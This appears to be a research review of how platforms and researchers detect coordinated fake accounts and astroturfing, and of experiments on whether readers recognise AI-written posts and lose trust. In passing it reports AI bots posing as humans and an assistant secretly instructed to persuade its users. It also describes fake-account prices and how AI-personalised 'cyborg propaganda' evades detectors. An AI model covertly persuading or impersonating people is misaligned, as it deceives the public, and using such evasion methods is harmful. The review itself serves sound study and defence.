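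Detection errors affect some kinds of channels more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis tuned their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, it also flagged 17% of ordinary channels, or about four ordinary channels for every one it caught. It flagged around 30% of channels devoted to "alternative" geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared words had the opposite bias during the June 2025 war, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or official statements are the most likely to look like a campaign.

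In the simulation, the detectors also flagged some channels whose owners were not part of the campaign but believed its claims and repeated them. Removing those channels would punish people the campaign had deceived.

Meta made several mistakes with real political groups in the autumn of 2026. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the company restricted a Senate candidate in Florida, the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, and the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on content, criticised the company for the removals. Meta's automation enforces many rules, so these cases are not direct evidence about its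 search for fake networks. They do show the harm a wrong removal can do, since a campaign that loses its page shortly before a vote can't recover the lost days.

### Takedown reports and Twitter's data

After Facebook introduced its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour in 2018, it began to publish descriptions of the networks it removed. These reports give the country and the number of accounts, and usually quote some posts. They helped establish a common vocabulary, but readers have to rely on Meta's description of what it found.

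From 2018, Twitter released the posts of accounts it had linked to state-backed operations, and it later gave some of these files to a group of approved researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The networks it studied included some linked to Russia, China and Iran, and some run by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

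The last big release covered the six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the 2022 midterm elections. Twitter gave the posts to outside researchers on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. The observatory and DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November.

Researchers studying foreign interference in an election counted reactions to the networks' 705,864 tweets and found that 592,333 had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 reactions, but real Americans still dominated the conversations the operators tried to enter. Tweets without likes may still have had readers, so these counts don't prove that the networks had no effect, but they are much more informative than the number of accounts removed. The researchers also found a few of the Iranian accounts on Reddit, which Twitter couldn't have seen from its own records, and discussed how far Twitter's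 evidence supported its claims about who was responsible.

Ariyarathne and colleagues took their 32 campaigns from these files, and Di Marco and colleagues used them to estimate how far different operations could spread a message through retweets. In their simulations, accounts from some campaigns, but not others, were as well placed to do this as the most central accounts in the network. But no comparable collection exists for the years since ChatGPT appeared, so researchers in 2026 are testing their detectors mostly on operations whose staff wrote by hand.

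### Fewer disclosures after 2022

X stopped releasing such data under its new owner. In August 2026, X announced that it had taken down a Chinese bot farm, but it released no data set with the announcement. DiResta calls this the company's first public takedown in years.

DiResta says that political opponents portrayed the research as a censorship scheme. One target was a project she helped run during the 2020 election, which accepted tips from the State Department's Global Engagement Center. According to DiResta, the center sent 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and the project passed nine to the platforms, which ignored some of what the project sent. She is defending her own work, but the documents are public. The center has since closed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that the Trump administration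 has scaled back government efforts against foreign disinformation in elections.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared what the companies published during their 2025 test:

- TikTok gave the most detail, including separate descriptions of covert influence operations, and was the only company that answered the researchers' questions.
- Meta counted the fake accounts it removed from Facebook but gave no equivalent figure for Instagram.
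- YouTube and Bluesky published partial annual figures for spam and similar offences.
- X's latest report covered 2024.

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where an account is based, which once could be checked only with the platform's own records. Users soon found popular accounts that posed as American Trump supporters but were apparently based abroad. A location is weak evidence by itself, because the label can be wrong for people who travel or use a VPN (software that hides a user's location), and an account based abroad may belong to a real American who lives there. Operators can also use a VPN to disguise where they are, so the label works best against those who did not expect it.

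### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections, and to let qualified researchers study public data. Since October 2025, approved researchers can also request non-public data.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The Commission objected that X sold its blue checkmark, once a sign that it had confirmed who an account belonged to, to anyone who paid, without properly checking the buyer's identity. It also objected that X's archive of advertisements was hard to use and that X put unjustified obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data. These practices made it harder for users and researchers to recognise fake accounts, but the fine did not punish X for failing to remove them.

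EU DisinfoLab's newsletter *Disinfo Update* (November 2026) describes the Commission's enforcement of the Act as understaffed. The Commission fined X about two years after opening its case, while operators of fake accounts can replace them within days.

### The November 2026 midterms

On 14 October 2026, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to influence operations from Iran, China and Russia. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that the accounts had targeted candidates "across the political spectrum", but that X did not say how many were linked to each country. Twitter disclosed more in 2022, when researchers could see which network each tweet came from and how many likes it had.

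The number is also hard to compare with X's other totals. The company announced a total of about 200,000 accounts in August. In July it removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts that posted automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Each total covers a different kind of account, so nobody can tell from them whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

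Some networks survived the October removals. On 30 October, Graphika reported that accounts linked to Spamouflage were posing as American voters on X, as they had before the 2024 election. One account appeared to have replaced another that X had removed (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog on Philippine culture but posted divisive material about the United States. Graphika could not determine whether it had been hijacked or bought. Darren Linvill saw "no chance" that the network would sway any real political conversation and considered its harassment of Chinese people abroad more effective.

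Russian operators also spread invented claims about Democratic candidates, altered videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news organisations, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

Meta again limited campaign ads in the week before the vote (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*). This restricts openly political advertisers but does little about fake accounts that post for free. In August, 18 members of Congress had complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company was weakening its election safeguards (Graham, 2026, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards*). TikTok's statement in October stressed the app's security and reliability (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*). Google's security staff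 publish a regular bulletin listing the influence operations whose YouTube channels the company has closed. Most entries are short, with a country, a topic and a number of channels.

### Buying fake engagement to see what survives

Companies' own figures can't show how many fakes they miss. The NATO centre therefore buys fake engagement so that it has a known number of fakes to follow. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran the sixth of these tests between September and November 2025.

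The researchers opened 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 harmless posts. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 100,000 reactions. The researchers counted how many reactions remained after four weeks and how many fake accounts still existed after five.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) | Reactions left after four weeks, 2024 | Reactions left after four weeks, 2025 |
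|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 | 99% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 | 62% | 43% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 | 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 | 93% | 79% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 | Not tested | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | About 1,800 | 99% | 70% |

The price per surviving account is the purchase price divided by the share of accounts that remained. It is a rough guide, since the accounts on sale may differ from those that delivered the reactions. For TikTok, the report gives 68% in one place and 83% in another.

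X accounts are among the cheapest to buy, but X removes so many that one that lasts costs about as much as one on TikTok, which removes very few. An operator who needs 1,000 accounts to last five weeks would pay about €10 on Instagram, €70 on X and €260 on Bluesky. Except on VKontakte, prices are too low to deter a government or even a small business.

Removing an account does not always remove its reactions, such as likes, which matter more to an operator who buys amplifier accounts than the accounts themselves do. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts but left 70% of the reactions in place, and Bluesky left all of the reactions.

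On average, the platforms removed 50% of the accounts, compared with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. This is an improvement, but the average gives every platform equal weight, and without VKontakte it would be 43%. Reactions also disappeared faster than in 2024 on all six previously tested platforms. On YouTube, 97% of purchased reactions survived for four weeks in 2020, compared with 56% in 2025.

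Most social media posts attract attention in their first day or two, so delivery speed also matters. Sellers delivered 96% of orders within 72 hours in 2024, but only 77% in 2025. The researchers interpret the slower delivery as a sign that platforms were blocking more of the fakes on arrival. Fake engagement that lasts three days may still cause a ranking system to show a post to more people.

The researchers then reported a sample of the surviving accounts to the platforms. No platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed 2.5%, but it had already deleted 82% of the original accounts, so those left were probably the hardest to recognise. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers pointed out but left similar activity on others. Its staff can evidently identify the activity when it is reported, but its automated systems miss it.

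The 2025 test included advertisements for the first time. The researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes, and for another €121 they got 17,442 fake comments. They received more than three times the comments they had ordered on Instagram but none on TikTok. An operator who buys advertisements doesn't need fake accounts to spread a post, because the platform shows it to real people.

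These tests measure how platforms deal with cheap commercial bots on non-political posts, and provide little evidence about carefully built personas such as the invented journalists from Iran. Most of the bots' other activity promoted cryptocurrency scams and businesses. But the researchers also found some bots amplifying political posts on every platform except Instagram, including videos that praised China's armed forces.

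### What fake accounts cost

The price of a fake account is a useful measure because it rises when platforms make sign-up harder. Most platforms ask for a phone number, so sellers rent numbers that can receive a single verification message. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices and, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, includes data from more than 500 manipulation services.

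In the index, the lowest prices for a verification message in 2025 were a few euro cents, with YouTube's the highest. Prices rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram between 2024 and 2025, fell for X and VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok. Finished accounts became more expensive on every platform that the NATO centre followed in both years. The two prices can move in opposite directions, as on VKontakte, where verification became cheaper and accounts much more expensive. Besides verifying a phone number, a seller has to keep the account from being removed until somebody buys it.

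Daily data on fake account prices could show whether a platform's new defence works, since a successful one should raise prices within days. But prices also depend on demand and the cost of phone numbers in each country, so a rise before an election might mean that more people are buying.

Payments give a rough idea of the sellers' size. Latvia's financial intelligence unit traced four of the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers' own addresses. One address, probably Russian-run, had received about $265,000 in 26 months, and a seller labelled as British had received $124,000. Both sellers probably used other addresses too, so these are minimum figures. The first address was busiest in 2024, a year with many elections, and received much less afterwards.

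### Cyborg propaganda

All these defences look for accounts that are fake, or that one operator controls. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe a kind of campaign that uses neither. They call it "cyborg propaganda": many real people post messages, under their own names, that an AI system has written for them on a central organiser's instructions. It works in four steps:

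1. The organiser, sometimes alerted by software that monitors social media, decides on a message, such as opposition to a tax bill.
2. A language model writes a different version for each supporter, based on their earlier posts, background and way of writing.
3. Supporters get a notification on their phones, open an app and publish their version with a couple of taps.
4. The software tracks which versions do well and adjusts the next round.

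Some tools for coordinating posts by real people already exist. The app Act.IL gave volunteers tasks in support of Israel until 2022. Greenfly, a commercial service, offers to "synchronize an army of advocates". LogiVote writes a unique comment for each user to post, and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues treat the companies' advertising as evidence of what the services offer, not of how customers have used them. Nobody has measured how many people post this way or whether it changes opinions.

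Sign-up and device checks don't flag the accounts, because each one belongs to a real person with their own phone. The supporters would also pass all of Reddit's human verification checks. Matching the wording fails too, because each text is different and imitates its supposed author. A detector that compares meaning might flag 5,000 people making the same argument within minutes of each other, but genuine anger about a tax bill could produce a similar pattern.

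Platform rules leave the same gap. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers only networks in which fake accounts are central. Its broader 2018 wording could have covered a hidden organiser, but Kunst and colleagues cite research showing that Meta later narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors". They see a similar weakness in laws such as the EU's AI Act, which separate human speech from machine output, because an AI-written post counts as human speech once a person approves it.

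These campaigns are astroturfing, even though every account is real, because they deceive readers by hiding the organiser. Readers who see 5,000 differently worded posts assume that 5,000 people separately decided to write something, and they would judge the posts differently if each carried the name of the campaign app. There is still a reasonable defence of the campaigns. Parties and unions have always given volunteers scripts, and a supporter who posts an AI-written message may sincerely agree with it. Kunst and colleagues accept that such tools could help ordinary people compete with rich organisations that already dominate online debate.

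Banning the posts would mean punishing citizens for political speech, so Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the organisers. They would classify the companies that run these apps as political action committees, which must disclose their funding in the United States. They would also give researchers access to platform data and set standards that penalise platforms for boosting this kind of content.

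Disclosure rules would be difficult to enforce, since neither the organiser nor the person posting has much reason to comply. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting before the midterms in which 35% of the TikTok influencers it approached agreed to promote a candidate without disclosing the payment. Because they were real people with real followers, a search for fake accounts would not have found them.

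## Measured effects on trust in reviews and discussion

Fake accounts may do harm without persuading anyone if they make readers doubt real users. Measuring that harm requires finding out whether readers can recognise fake or AI-written posts, whether suspicion makes them less trusting, and whether lower trust changes their behaviour. Many experiments test recognition and a fair number test trust, but there is very little data on behaviour. Almost none of the work deals with coordinated accounts specifically.

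### Recognising AI-written posts

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put 36 people and 30 bots on a Mastodon social network without telling the people how many bots there were. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The people correctly identified whether other users were people or bots 42% of the time. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) then showed 1,095 other people ten replies each from those discussions and had them click on any they thought a bot had written. They were also right 42% of the time, and only two sorted all ten correctly.

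That sounds worse than tossing a coin, but a coin is the wrong comparison. Bots wrote about 85% of the replies in the original discussions (2,566 of 3,025). If the survey had the same mix, a reader who called every reply a bot's would have scored 85%. A reader who picked four replies in ten at random would have scored

0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.43

which is almost exactly the result. The participants seem to have guessed, and to have guessed "human" too often.

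Later experiments are easier to compare with random guessing. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, told an OpenAI model to write reviews of varying length with spelling mistakes, then showed 300 British adults both these and real Amazon reviews. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people a real Reddit conversation next to an AI-generated one and asked them to pick the real one. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people said whether their teammates were human or AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested posts that a model had rewritten. For the last two studies, the table leaves out "not sure" answers and averages the success rates for AI and human authors.

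| Experiment | What people judged | Right answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radivojevic and colleagues | Replies in discussion threads | 42% | About 43%, as above |
| Meng and colleagues | Product reviews, half of them AI-written | 50.8% | 50% |
| *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* | Teammates | 52% | 50% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Pairs of Reddit conversations | 61% | 50% |
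| *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* | Original and AI-altered posts | 63% | 50% |

The two highest scores are a little hard to interpret. Bouleimen and colleagues put the real conversation beside the fake one, which probably made the task easier, and websites don't offer readers that comparison. In the LinkedIn study, readers called 43% of the altered posts AI-written, compared with 22% of the originals, so its conclusion that readers do not notice the alteration is a little too strong.

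Detection rates also varied by model. People picked out the real Reddit conversation 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other one, and 56% of the time when Llama 3, a downloadable model, had written it. On LinkedIn, readers recognised 49% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37% of those altered by Gemma 3, a small downloadable model. Two comparisons are limited evidence, but both suggest that operators who run a model on their own machines to avoid bans do not produce text that is easier to spot.

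Some readers are much better than others at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which people who use language models for writing every day recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Training helps other people less, and in one study it raised their accuracy only to about 55%. The best judges in Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment relied mostly on style, such as a lack of sarcasm or too much formality, and an operator can ask a model to fix both.

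Meng and colleagues also had chatbots judge the reviews, and the chatbots did no better than people. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of fake negative ones, which would help a seller who attacks a rival with fake reviews. The chatbots tended to label most reviews as real. The dedicated detector that Jabarian and Imas tested made almost no mistakes on similar text, so a platform can detect AI writing far better than its readers can.

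These experiments all measure whether people recognise AI text, not whether they recognise astroturfing. The reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook wrote their own reviews, and the wording did not necessarily show that the reviews were fake. Some of these tests would count an honest customer's review as fake if a chatbot had corrected its grammar.

### Real people mistaken for bots

People also mistake humans for AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, participants judged their AI teammates to be AI in 30.8% of cases and their human teammates to be AI in 27.6%. Suppose that one account in ten on a forum is AI-run and members judge at those rates. Of 1,000 accounts, they would correctly suspect 31 of the 100 AI accounts and wrongly suspect 248 of the 900 human ones, so about nine in ten suspected accounts would belong to real people. This example shows why accusations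 are unreliable wherever most accounts are real. It isn't a forecast, because forum members don't judge every account they see, as the participants had to.

The best field data on which accounts people suspect of being bots comes from Botometer, a tool that let anyone check a Twitter account. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed its logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Removing bulk searches by researchers and software left 1.18 million checks of about 835,000 accounts.

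The accounts that people checked with Botometer had a median age of nearly four years, about twice that of active accounts in general, and about four times as many followers, which does not fit the usual idea of a bot. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as a sign of a bot, were barely more common among them (9.6% against 8.8%). People mostly checked accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency or promoted something. They seldom checked fans of Korean pop music, who post in large volumes under pseudonyms. People may suspect accounts for what they advocate, or Botometer's mostly English-speaking users may rarely have come across the fans.

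Suspicion also followed the news. Elmas's clearest example is Elon Musk's account, which 217 people checked on 5 August 2022, the most for any account in a single day. Musk was then in a legal fight with Twitter over how many bots it had. In October 2022, he blamed a "bot attack" when users voted down his proposal for peace in Ukraine. Later that month, many people checked the same group of Ukrainian- and Russian-language accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president.

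Crowds did better than individuals. Elmas found 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. By August 2026, Twitter (now X) had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with about 13% of all checked accounts. Among the 801, accounts that mainly argued in replies had the lowest bot scores, and Elmas suggests that a crowd checking a combative opponent is usually checking a human. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum whose members judge images and videos together, based on the same idea that many weak judgements can add up to a good one.

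Publicly accusing someone of being a bot does more damage than checking privately. Elmas cites Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), who found that people on Twitter increasingly call others bots to discredit them in political arguments. Markos Moulitsas described the same habit at Daily Kos, and politicians made the same accusation against opponents of data centres.

Some people are more likely than others to be mistaken for AI or falsely accused of using it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student whose professor accused her of using AI. Both thought the way they wrote was the reason. Two writers who ran their own work through popular AI detectors got far more false positives than the makers advertise, and suspected that their neurodivergence played a part.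 These are individual cases and a small sample, so they can't show how much more often this happens to autistic people. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI, also lists a Reddit thread about call-centre staff who are tired of callers mistaking them for machines.

### What suspicion does to trust

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2019) on Airbnb host profiles. When every profile was labelled as AI-written, people trusted the hosts about as much as when every profile was by a human. When they saw a mixture, they trusted the hosts with AI-labelled profiles significantly less, which researchers call the Replicant Effect. The label seems to matter only when it sets some people apart from others, as it could on a social platform with both real and AI-run accounts.

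The difference is causal because the researchers decided who saw which profiles. But unlike readers of a covert campaign, the participants were told which profiles AI had supposedly written. The same limitation applies to a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, cited by Dibia, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust even among people who already suspected it. The effect is not universal, since the text-message study found none.

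Elmas, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found that labeling some content as AI-generated made people see it as less authentic and the unlabeled content next to it as more authentic. Requiring honest bots to identify themselves, as Reddit does with its "[App]" label, could therefore help astroturfers by making undeclared bots slightly more believable. The experiment didn't test Reddit's labels, so this is only a plausible risk.

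*A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) reports that Yan and colleagues (2023) found people exaggerate how many bots there are and how easily others fall for them. Exposure to bots made both errors worse. This is the closest any experiment has come to showing how fake accounts, and not just AI text, could damage trust in discussion. Readers who overestimate the number of bots will also discount real opinions. But the experiment measured beliefs about bots, not whether people took part in discussions less.

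In Radivojevic and colleagues' survey, people felt less comfortable reading replies they believed were from bots. This is weaker evidence because participants decided for themselves which replies came from bots, and may have chosen the ones that already made them uncomfortable. Readers rated LinkedIn posts altered by Gemma as less trustworthy than those altered by Claude, although they recognised fewer of the Gemma posts as AI. The lower trust must have come at least partly from something other than recognising AI, such as worse writing.

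### Surveys on trust in reviews

The longest-running survey on trust in reviews comes from BrightLocal, a company that sells marketing tools to local businesses. *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) reports that 49% of 1,002 American adults recruited through SurveyMonkey said they trust online reviews as much as personal recommendations. This is a demanding standard, since the other 51% includes anyone who finds reviews useful but would rather ask a friend.

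Murphy says only that trust has "fluctuated over time". In *From Stars to Skepticism*, a podcast with a BrightLocal researcher, Sterling and Blumenthal describe a sharp drop in trust and cite increasingly sophisticated fake reviews, especially AI-written ones, as part of the background. The survey can't test that explanation because it asks different people each year and doesn't separate the effect of fake reviews from the effects of other changes.

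Even the year-to-year changes need caution. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of people who always read reviews rose from 29% to 41%, the share who would only use a business with at least 4.5 stars rose from 17% to 31%, and the share who used ChatGPT or similar tools for local recommendations rose from 6% to 45%. Some of this is surely real, particularly the growth in AI use. But when so many answers move by more than ten points in one year, a change in the panel or the questionnaire may be part of the reason.

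If shoppers are demanding higher ratings, sellers have more reason to cheat. The seller in the earlier example, who needed 12 fake reviews to reach 4.25 stars, would need 28 to reach 4.5.

Yelp paid for a YouGov survey of more than 2,350 people who use reviews. According to BestLyfe Group's press release *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026), 88% opposed AI-generated reviews and 83% said they would avoid a business if they learned it had fake or paid-for reviews. Yelp benefits from this finding because it advertises its own filtering of suspicious reviews. The survey also left out people who have stopped using reviews, and they would show the greatest loss of trust.

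### Showing readers the fakes

Platforms usually delete the fake reviews they catch without comment. *A Tangled Web*, by Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith, tested whether platforms would do better to leave the fakes visible and marked, as Yelp does. In early 2014, 554 people chose restaurants on one of five versions of a review site built for the study. People whose version linked to the caught fakes clicked more than people whose version silently removed them (7.2 clicks against 5.3). They also chose restaurants with slightly fewer fakes, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

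In a second experiment, 109 people each got $4 in chips to divide among four versions of the site according to how much they trusted each one. Someone who trusted all four equally would have put $1 on each.

| What the site did with caught fakes | Average bet |
|---|---|
| Removed them silently | $0.56 |
| Linked to them at the bottom of the page | $0.65 |
| Removed them, and showed a score for review quality | $1.28 |
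| Linked to them, and showed the score | $1.51 |

Most of the gain came from the 1-to-5 score, which was based on the ratio of fake to genuine reviews. It added 71 cents by itself, while the link to the fakes added 9 cents. Few participants opened the page of fakes, so the link probably worked as a sign that somebody was checking.

Participants saw the versions in random order, so the differences are causal in that sense. But they saw all four side by side and had to take a dollar from one site to give it to another, so the results show which design people prefer when they can compare them. A visitor to a single site can't compare it with a version that doesn't mention fakes, and might trust the whole site less after seeing a list of them.

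The published version, *A Tangled Web*, appeared in 2020, and its publicity overstated the findings. The headline of *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, claims an increase of 80%. That figure is the share of people surveyed who agreed that they trust a platform more if it shows fake reviews, not the amount by which their trust rose. A Los Angeles Times columnist found the whole argument jarring in *Fake reviews should stay online, researchers say. I’m not so sure* (2020). The sensible reading is that a short summary of how many fake reviews a business has had may help both shoppers and the site, and that the reviews themselves add little.

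### Stated distrust and continued use

In the BrightLocal survey, 97% of people read reviews of local businesses and 93% had bought something after reading them, although 70% had regretted such a purchase and only about half trust reviews as much as a friend. BrightLocal wrote that tolerance for bad actors "has completely evaporated". That may describe what people say they want, since nearly all of them favour some punishment for businesses that use fake reviews, but they still use reviews.

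Shoppers who can't try a product before buying it may reasonably rely on reviews they distrust, because a doubtful review can be better than none. Distrust can also protect people, as it did in Akesson and colleagues' shopping experiment. But lower trust does harm if readers dismiss honest reviews along with fake ones, and the surveys don't measure whether they do.

Dibia collected 863 Amazon reviews with one to three stars from 78 bestselling books in early 2026 and used a language model to find those in which the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Only 4.4% did, but the share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews). It was 5.7% for gardening books, where reviewers pointed to invented authors and AI-generated pictures. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic, but in other cases several reviewers of the same book independently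 gave specific evidence.

The most suspected book averaged 4.1 stars and was still on a bestseller list, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. This is hard to reconcile with Yelp's survey, in which 83% said they would avoid a business with fake reviews. However, suspected AI use in a book is different from fake reviews, and buyers who look only at the star rating would not see the complaints. Dibia also sampled only bestsellers, so the sample would exclude any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion.

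The evidence from discussion sites is thinner still, and there appears to be no published survey that asks forum members whether they have left because of fake accounts. Elmas found that 17.1% of accounts checked with Botometer, a bot-detection tool, later disappeared from a sample of public tweets, compared with 14.3% of accounts not yet checked. But users can't see that their account has been checked, so the check can't have driven anyone away. Whatever made the accounts look suspicious, such as a burst of posting, may also explain why they later went quiet.

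Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025) summarises a study by Burtch, Lee and Chen, which found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after language models arrived, but not in Reddit's forums for developers. The researchers suggest that social ties protected the Reddit forums. The decline on Stack Overflow most likely happened because programmers put their questions to a chatbot instead. The study does not cover fake accounts.

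The best causal evidence on continued use comes from an experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which people whose AI assistant had secret instructions to persuade them were slightly less willing to keep using it. This result may not apply to forums, because participants were judging a chatbot they had used for twelve weeks, and people may stay on a forum for its other members.

### Separating coordinated accounts from AI content

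No study has yet shown how much coordinated fake accounts, as opposed to AI content in general, reduce trust. One reason is that since late 2022, people have also met AI text in search results, work emails, homework and honest product reviews, and have read many news stories about bots. A survey that finds lower trust in 2026 than in 2020 can't separate the effect of fake accounts from these other influences. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users treat legal advice from AI, also can't establish why attitudes changed over time, and some of its 153 posts may themselves be astroturfing for AI legal services.

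The experiments avoid the problem of timing, but most vary only whether people believe that AI wrote something. An astroturfing campaign deceives readers about who is speaking and how many people agree, even when humans write the posts. A reader might accept a stranger using a chatbot to write a comment but object strongly to one advertising agency posing as twenty strangers. Nobody seems to have compared the two reactions.

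Researchers could easily test how learning about fake or AI-written comments affects trust in other discussions. They could show everyone the same thread, then tell one group that some of the commenters had used AI to write, tell another that a single company had posted those comments under several names, and tell a third nothing. Each group would then rate how much it trusted a different thread with no fakes in it. Because readers can rarely spot a campaign by themselves, the experiment would measure the effect of exposing one, which is also how most people learn about campaigns.

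When r/ChangeMyView's moderators disclosed the University of Zurich's accounts, they created something close to a field test. Researchers could compare how many people posted there before and after the disclosure with the numbers in similar forums. The announcement also brought press coverage and curious visitors, which could hide the loss of existing members. Still, comparing only people who were regular members beforehand would give better evidence on whether such disclosures drive people away than any survey published so far.
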